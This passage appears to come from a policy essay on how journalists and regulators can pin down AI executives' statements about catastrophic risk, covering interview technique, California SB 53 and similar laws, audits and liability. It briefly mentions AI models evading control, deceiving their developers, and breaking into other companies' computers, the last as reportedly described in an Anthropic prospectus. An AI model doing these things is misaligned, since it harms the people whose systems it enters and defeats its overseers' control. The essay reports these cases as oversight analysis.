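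A journalist can report the answer accurately in one sentence: "Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go 'really, really badly', but did not define 'badly' or give a date." A follow-up question, such as "How much of that 25% is human extinction?", could have prevented most of the confusion.

### Questions that are harder to dodge

Journalists who ask "What is your p(doom)?" leave the executive to choose the outcome, the time span and the assumptions. Amodei was more specific about a narrower subject in July 2025, when he told the Big Technology Podcast that there was a 20 or 25% chance that AI models would stop improving within two years, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). That estimate has an outcome and a deadline, so anyone can check in July 2027 whether the models stopped improving.

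When journalists ask about catastrophe, they should also state what the question assumes. Suppose an executive sees a 25% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2035, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. The executive's answer should be 20% if the question assumes that somebody builds it, and 5% if it doesn't. If the journalist doesn't specify, two executives who agree may give these different answers, and the journalist may compare them as if they disagreed.

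These three questions could replace "What is your p(doom)?":

1. "If somebody builds superintelligence by 2035, what is the chance that it causes human extinction by 2045? A range is fine."
2. "What could you learn in the next 12 months that would double your estimate of that risk, and what would halve it?"
3. "What result in your own safety tests would make you delay your next model by at least three months, even if your competitors released theirs?"

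An executive who refuses to give a number can still say what evidence would change their mind. The answer gives outsiders something to watch for, and "nothing would" is also worth reporting.

The question about delaying a model is about a decision the executive controls, so it is harder to avoid by saying that nobody can predict the future. Questions about decisions can also lead to facts. In March 2025, an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, and asked for specific examples of how the mission had affected the company's products and strategy. Amodei cited a release that Anthropic had delayed by about six months, which a reporter could investigate. Forlini wanted the same kind of detail from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation posts did not name any project that could be shut down to reduce the danger.

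Specific questions may also produce more refusals, as they do on earnings calls. But a refusal to answer a clear question is easier to report accurately than a vague answer to a vague question. Reporters should ask the three questions separately, because an executive asked all three at once can answer the easiest and ignore the rest.

### Following up

Politicians often leave questions unanswered, even in long interviews. *How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews* (Bull and Mayer, 1993) analysed eight television interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 British election campaign. Each politician failed to answer more than half the questions. An interviewer who asks only once will therefore often get no answer.

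The right follow-up depends on how the speaker avoided the question. In *Answers and Evasions* (2001), the sociologist Steven Clayman distinguished open from covert resistance. People who openly decline to answer usually try to limit the damage, for example by giving a reason. An interviewer can test that reason. If an executive says a precise figure would be misleading, the interviewer can ask for a range.

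People who covertly resist a question try to make their reply look like an answer, sometimes by changing the question slightly before answering it. The interviewer should then point out the change and repeat the original question, for example, "You've told me about jobs, but I asked about extinction." Gary Marcus did much the same at the 2023 Senate hearing.

Rogers and Norton found that listeners notice more dodges when they can see the question, so a broadcaster can leave it on the screen and a newspaper can print it in full above the reply. Journalists often need to repeat a question only once, since an executive who refuses on principle will probably refuse again.

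### Sorting the answers in one interview

On 10 September 2025, the American commentator Tucker Carlson published an interview with Altman. The table classifies five of his answers, using the transcript from The Singju Post (2025).

| Carlson's question | Altman's answer | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI radically concentrate power? | It "looks like not", though that could change | Answered | He gave his current view and said he might revise it |
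| What criteria did OpenAI use for ChatGPT's moral rules? | OpenAI consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and then made some decisions; he likes to "treat our adult users like adults" | Partly answered | He described the process and one principle, but not how OpenAI chose between conflicting moral views |
| Who made those decisions? | He doesn't like to "dox" (publicly identify) his team, but he is the person to hold accountable | Refused | He would not name the people, and gave a reason |
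| Will you allow governments to use your technology to kill people? | OpenAI is not going to build "killer attack drones" | Redirected | Carlson had asked what governments could do with the technology, not what OpenAI would build |
| Will the technology be part of the decisions that lead to killing? | He doesn't know how people in the military use ChatGPT, but suspects many ask it for advice | Partly answered | He said what was probably happening, but not what he would allow |

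Some of these labels are debatable. Altman did mention a "model behavior team" when Carlson asked who had made the decisions, so another reader might call that answer partial.

The answer about drones fits Clayman's description of covert resistance, because Altman replaced Carlson's question with a narrower one that was easier to answer. But he may not have meant to avoid the subject, and the label "redirected" doesn't imply that he did. Carlson spoke again before Altman had finished, and Altman replied that he had been about to discuss the military's use of ChatGPT.

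Carlson's follow-up was useful because it ruled out an answer about drones. Altman then volunteered that soldiers were probably already consulting ChatGPT. Carlson could have learned more by asking about a decision, such as whether OpenAI would cut off a military customer that used ChatGPT to choose targets. Instead he brought up rifle manufacturers and asked whether Altman was comfortable with his technology being used to kill people, which Altman could answer by describing his feelings, without committing to anything.

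### Reporting the answers

When a speaker declines to answer a question, journalists should report the question, the refusal, and any reason the speaker gave. For example, a reporter could write, "Altman would not name the people who set ChatGPT's moral rules, saying he didn't like to identify his staff." This is fair to him and shows readers what is missing. If the reporter used only his statement that he was accountable, readers would not know that he had refused to name anyone.

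Reporters should also keep hedges and limits in quotations. In the transcript, Altman tells Carlson that "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me". Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "The person you should hold accountable is me." The missing "I think" hardly matters, but without "for those calls", Altman seems to take responsibility for everything OpenAI does, when his answer was about ChatGPT's moral rules. Transcripts also contain mistakes, so reporters should check important quotations against the recording.

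A hedge can also show whose view a statement represents. Altman told Carlson that it would be reasonable for ChatGPT to alert the authorities when a young person talked seriously about suicide and OpenAI could not reach the parents. He added that this was "not yet like a final position of OpenAI's". A reporter who left out that caveat would present a suggestion as company policy.

Headlines often omit time spans. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the ten-year span of Hubinger's estimate. A 10% risk is about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years, but about 0.1% a year if spread over a century. The headline also combined his estimate with his separate remark that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, the headline gives a 10% chance that extinction is possible, a much weaker claim than his.

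Comparing an answer with the speaker's earlier ones can show a real change if the questions were similar. Amodei's three estimates were each for a different outcome, so the apparent rise from 10 or 20% to 25% may not be a trend. Even his two figures from 2023 don't fit together well, because "go wrong" covers more than "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" and should be at least as likely, yet he gave it the lower maximum. He was probably giving rough guesses both times, so a reporter should not present the difference as a change of mind.

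Other comparisons reveal more. Altman told Carlson in 2025 that he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few hands, but that events seemed to be going the other way. A year later he named the same danger as one of two ways AI could go "very badly". He had warned Carlson that his view might change, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but a reporter who had read both could ask him what happened in between. Amodei's view on slowing down changed more clearly. He dismissed the idea in 2024, but told CBS News in September 2026 that "we need to slow down."

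Reporters should not attribute a motive to a speaker without evidence. When Amodei published his essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Tangermann wrote in *Anthropic CEO Warns* that AI leaders had much to gain from "striking fear into the hearts of their investors", and that the industry was "hoping to sell itself as a panacea". Readers should know about that interest, but the claim about the industry's intention would need support, such as an internal message or a witness. Fortune (2026) handled the essay better, pointing out that the warnings suited Anthropic's brand but that this did not make Amodei insincere.

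A single word can also imply an attitude. TechRadar wrote that Amodei "blithely" gave his 25% estimate, which suggests that he did not care. Readers who saw only the article could not judge whether that was true.

### Does pressing for numbers reward false precision?

The history of Amodei's estimate supports Hassabis's objection that a p(doom) implies false precision. The number spread widely, but the outcome it referred to kept changing. Readers may also mistake a rough guess for a measurement. Axios compared Hubinger's giving a 10% estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Boeing could base such a figure on tests and accident records, but Hubinger had nothing comparable. If reporters give more attention to executives who offer a number, other executives may invent one.

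Readers interpret phrases like "very low" so differently that avoiding numbers doesn't make an answer more accurate. A range is usually better than either a phrase or a single figure. An executive who says "somewhere between 1% and 30%" is plainly estimating, but has still said that the danger isn't negligible. The reporter should print both ends of the range and ask how the executive arrived at them.

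Asking for a range does not fully solve the problem, because an editor can still put only the higher figure in the headline, as NewsBusters did. Some executives may have no basis for even a wide range. Pressing them would only produce an invented one, so the reporter would do better to ask which test result would delay their next model.

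## What can regulators require AI companies to say?

A company that refuses to answer a regulator can face a fine, whereas a journalist has to accept a refusal. So regulators can ask how a model scored on a particular test, set a deadline for the reply and penalise a false answer, instead of trying to work out what an executive means by "very low" risk.

Regulators can require companies to disclose facts, test results and plans, but this power works much less well on beliefs. If a law ordered Altman to state his p(doom), he could give any figure he liked, and nobody could show it was insincere unless he had told someone else something different. American courts are also wary of laws that compel opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech,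 because it forced them to express views on contested subjects.

A regulator that wants to know what people at an AI company believe about risk would do better to ask about records. It could ask whether anyone there has, in the past year, written down an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and what the estimate was. The company can check this, and a leaked memo could later show that its answer was false.

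### What the laws require

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Whenever they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, including the results.

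The law defines catastrophic risk far more exactly than most executives define "doom". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. But the law doesn't require companies to estimate how probable such an incident is.

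New York and Illinois have copied most of this in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act is broader, and its fines, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, are much larger.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Maximum penalty | Could an interview break it? |
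| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, test summaries, serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes |
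| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | Same as New York, with the framework and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Technical documentation and a public summary of training data; for the most powerful, also risk assessments and serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably not, though a false answer to a formal request could |

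A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million in Europe, while a first violation in an American state would cost it at most $1 million. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set that maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only a state's attorney general can seek the state penalties, and only from larger developers. Smaller developers must also obey the rule against misleading statements, but the laws set no fine for them if they break it.

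European officials can also ask a company their own questions. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. An answer that is true but leaves out what the Commission asked for could count as incomplete.

### Could "very low" break the law?

All three state laws forbid a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" (its most powerful ones) or about how it manages that risk. The rule isn't limited to written documents, so it could apply to what an executive says on a podcast while speaking for the company, and the company would pay the fine.

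There is an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A speaker has to meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely called a model safe without looking at the company's test results might meet only the first.

The attorney general would find it very hard to punish Altman's "very low", because it wasn't clearly about OpenAI's own models. She or he would also have to prove what "very low" meant and why it was misleading. If Altman had said that OpenAI's latest model could not help anyone attack a power grid, a test result could have shown he was wrong.

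Anthropic's statement in August that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast is a closer case, because the company's private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The statement was about something Anthropic had tried to measure, and the rule covers misleading statements as well as false ones. But the people who wrote it may have believed it, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, so a court might decide the wording was reasonable or the difference wasn't material.

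An executive who declines to answer has made no statement about risk, so the rule does not cover refusals. According to the National Law Review, New York's original text barred omissions as well as knowingly false or misleading statements, but only in documents that companies produced under the Act. The final version covers interviews but no longer mentions omissions. A half-truth could still violate it, as well as securities law.

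### Which tools work on which kinds of vagueness?

Requiring companies to publish safety frameworks helps most with hedged promises. A company that says it "takes safety seriously" must now describe how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, and an attorney general can penalise it for not following its own rules. But the threat of a penalty also gives the company a reason to write rules that are hard to break. California requires companies to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. One of its twelve co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state agency that receives companies' reports. New York may find it easier to demand more, because its law lets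 a new state office add publication requirements.

Because test summaries are required, a company that has tested a model under its framework can't simply leave out a bad result. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers will at least know that the information exists, and in Dye's model that knowledge makes silence informative.

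Incident reports are a remedy when companies describe something as possible after it has already happened. But in all three states the reports are exempt from public-records laws. Californians will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the only other one covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, that might not count. Anthropic described such break-ins in its prospectus, so investors may have learned more about them through securities law than the public would have through SB 53.

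Research on American mines suggests that anonymity weakens this tool. Since 2010, listed mining companies have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the records online. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines. After the change, official citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. The disclosures were specific and named the company responsible. An anonymised total would put much less pressure on any one AI company.

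Independent auditors can compare what a company publishes with what it knows. The Illinois law requires that they have access to the unredacted versions of published documents and that they report whether the company has substantially complied with the whole section on frameworks, which includes the rule against misleading statements. Read literally, the law would require them to check public claims about catastrophic risk against internal evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required one from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

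The company chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the audit. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that changed how pollution auditors were hired for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some auditors were chosen and paid by the factory they inspected, as usual. Others were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and faced spot checks. The second group was 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Illinois could adopt the same arrangement without changing what auditors look for.

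Whistleblowers can reveal that a document exists when outsiders may not know to ask for it. California and Illinois protect employees who report a substantial danger or a violation of the law, including a misleading public statement. If an employee in California shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. But the protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents, and only reports to officials or to certain people inside the company, so they would not have covered Jacob Coxon's posts on X. New York's final Act has no section on whistleblowers, so they must rely on the state's general employment law.

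Officials can question executives under oath about what they know, and lying is a crime. But an oath does little to stop a witness from changing the subject. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. "The company had an account there for about six months," the producer replied. This was true, but he had once had a personal account too. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again. Altman was under oath at the 2023 Senate hearing when he was asked about his worst fear and talked about jobs. The oath did not make his answer more specific, but Marcus's objection led him to give another.

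If a company pleads ignorance about a risk, evaluators inside it could run the missing test themselves. Three members of Congress, one of them a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They followed it with a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it among the two most comprehensive proposals so far. It is not yet law, and if the evaluators had to keep their findings secret, only the government would learn them, not the public. The same article reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

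Anthropic's proposal is weaker. Its draft federal bill would rely on registered evaluators whom the companies could pay, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also override some state AI laws. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Given the results from Gujarat, the question of who pays the evaluators deserves at least as much attention as the question of when the government can block a model.

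### Does liability make executives say less?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law's rule against misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since silence in interviews is probably safer. This objection is serious because if fear of liability made nearly every executive refuse to give a p(doom), forecasters would lose the candid answers they get now.

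So far, SB 53 doesn't seem to have stopped people at AI companies from talking about risk. It was in force throughout 2026, when Hubinger published his estimate and Amodei and Altman became more outspoken. They might have said even more without the law, though a possible $1 million fine is a small deterrent for companies of this size. The law may also discourage reassuring statements more than alarming ones, because after a disaster an attorney general would be far more likely to investigate an executive who had called the risk negligible than one who had exaggerated it.

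Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the risk of lawsuits makes companies disclose less. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave forecasts extra legal protection in 1995. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that companies made fewer forecasts when changes in the law reduced the risk of a lawsuit.

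One explanation for the last result is that managers who warn investors early give them less to sue over later. The rule in SB 53 offers no similar reward for speaking up in an interview, because an executive who refuses to answer hasn't violated it. The objection is therefore probably right about interviews, at least if the fines become large. It is much weaker for test results, which the company has to publish whether or not its executives want to discuss them.

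There is better evidence that disclosure rules make lawyers write more. Risk-factor sections in American annual reports grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, while the other sections grew by about 10%, according to figures the SEC cited when it changed its rules in 2020. The SEC now requires a summary of no more than two pages if the section is longer than 15 pages. The extra text can be useful, since share prices react more to specific warnings than to general ones. But regulators should expect boilerplate if they ask for "a description of material risks". Asking for the name of each test, the score, the threshold and the change since the last model leaves companies much less room for it. Illinois will require test summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to notice when a company drops a test or changes a threshold.

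### Protecting honest estimates

The good-faith exception already protects some candid estimates. California's legislators added it to the bill, and New York and Illinois adopted the same wording. But an executive can't be sure that an attorney general would consider an estimate of extinction risk "reasonable", because there is no accepted method for making one.

Legislators could protect any estimate that specifies an outcome, a date, a range and the reasoning behind it, unless the speaker knew it was false. "Between 1% and 10% by 2040, mostly from loss of control" would qualify if the speaker gave the reasoning, but "very low" would not. This would also protect some executives who deliberately gave a low figure. However, an attorney general could seldom win a case against them without a private record of a higher estimate, and the protection would not apply if such a record existed. The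 protection should not cover claims about test results, which the company can check before speaking.

A state could not protect executives from federal securities lawsuits, and no law could stop investors or employees from reacting badly to a risk estimate. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by running an anonymous survey of safety staff at every large developer and publishing the range of answers for each company. Nobody would have to defend an answer on an earnings call, though the answers would still be opinions.
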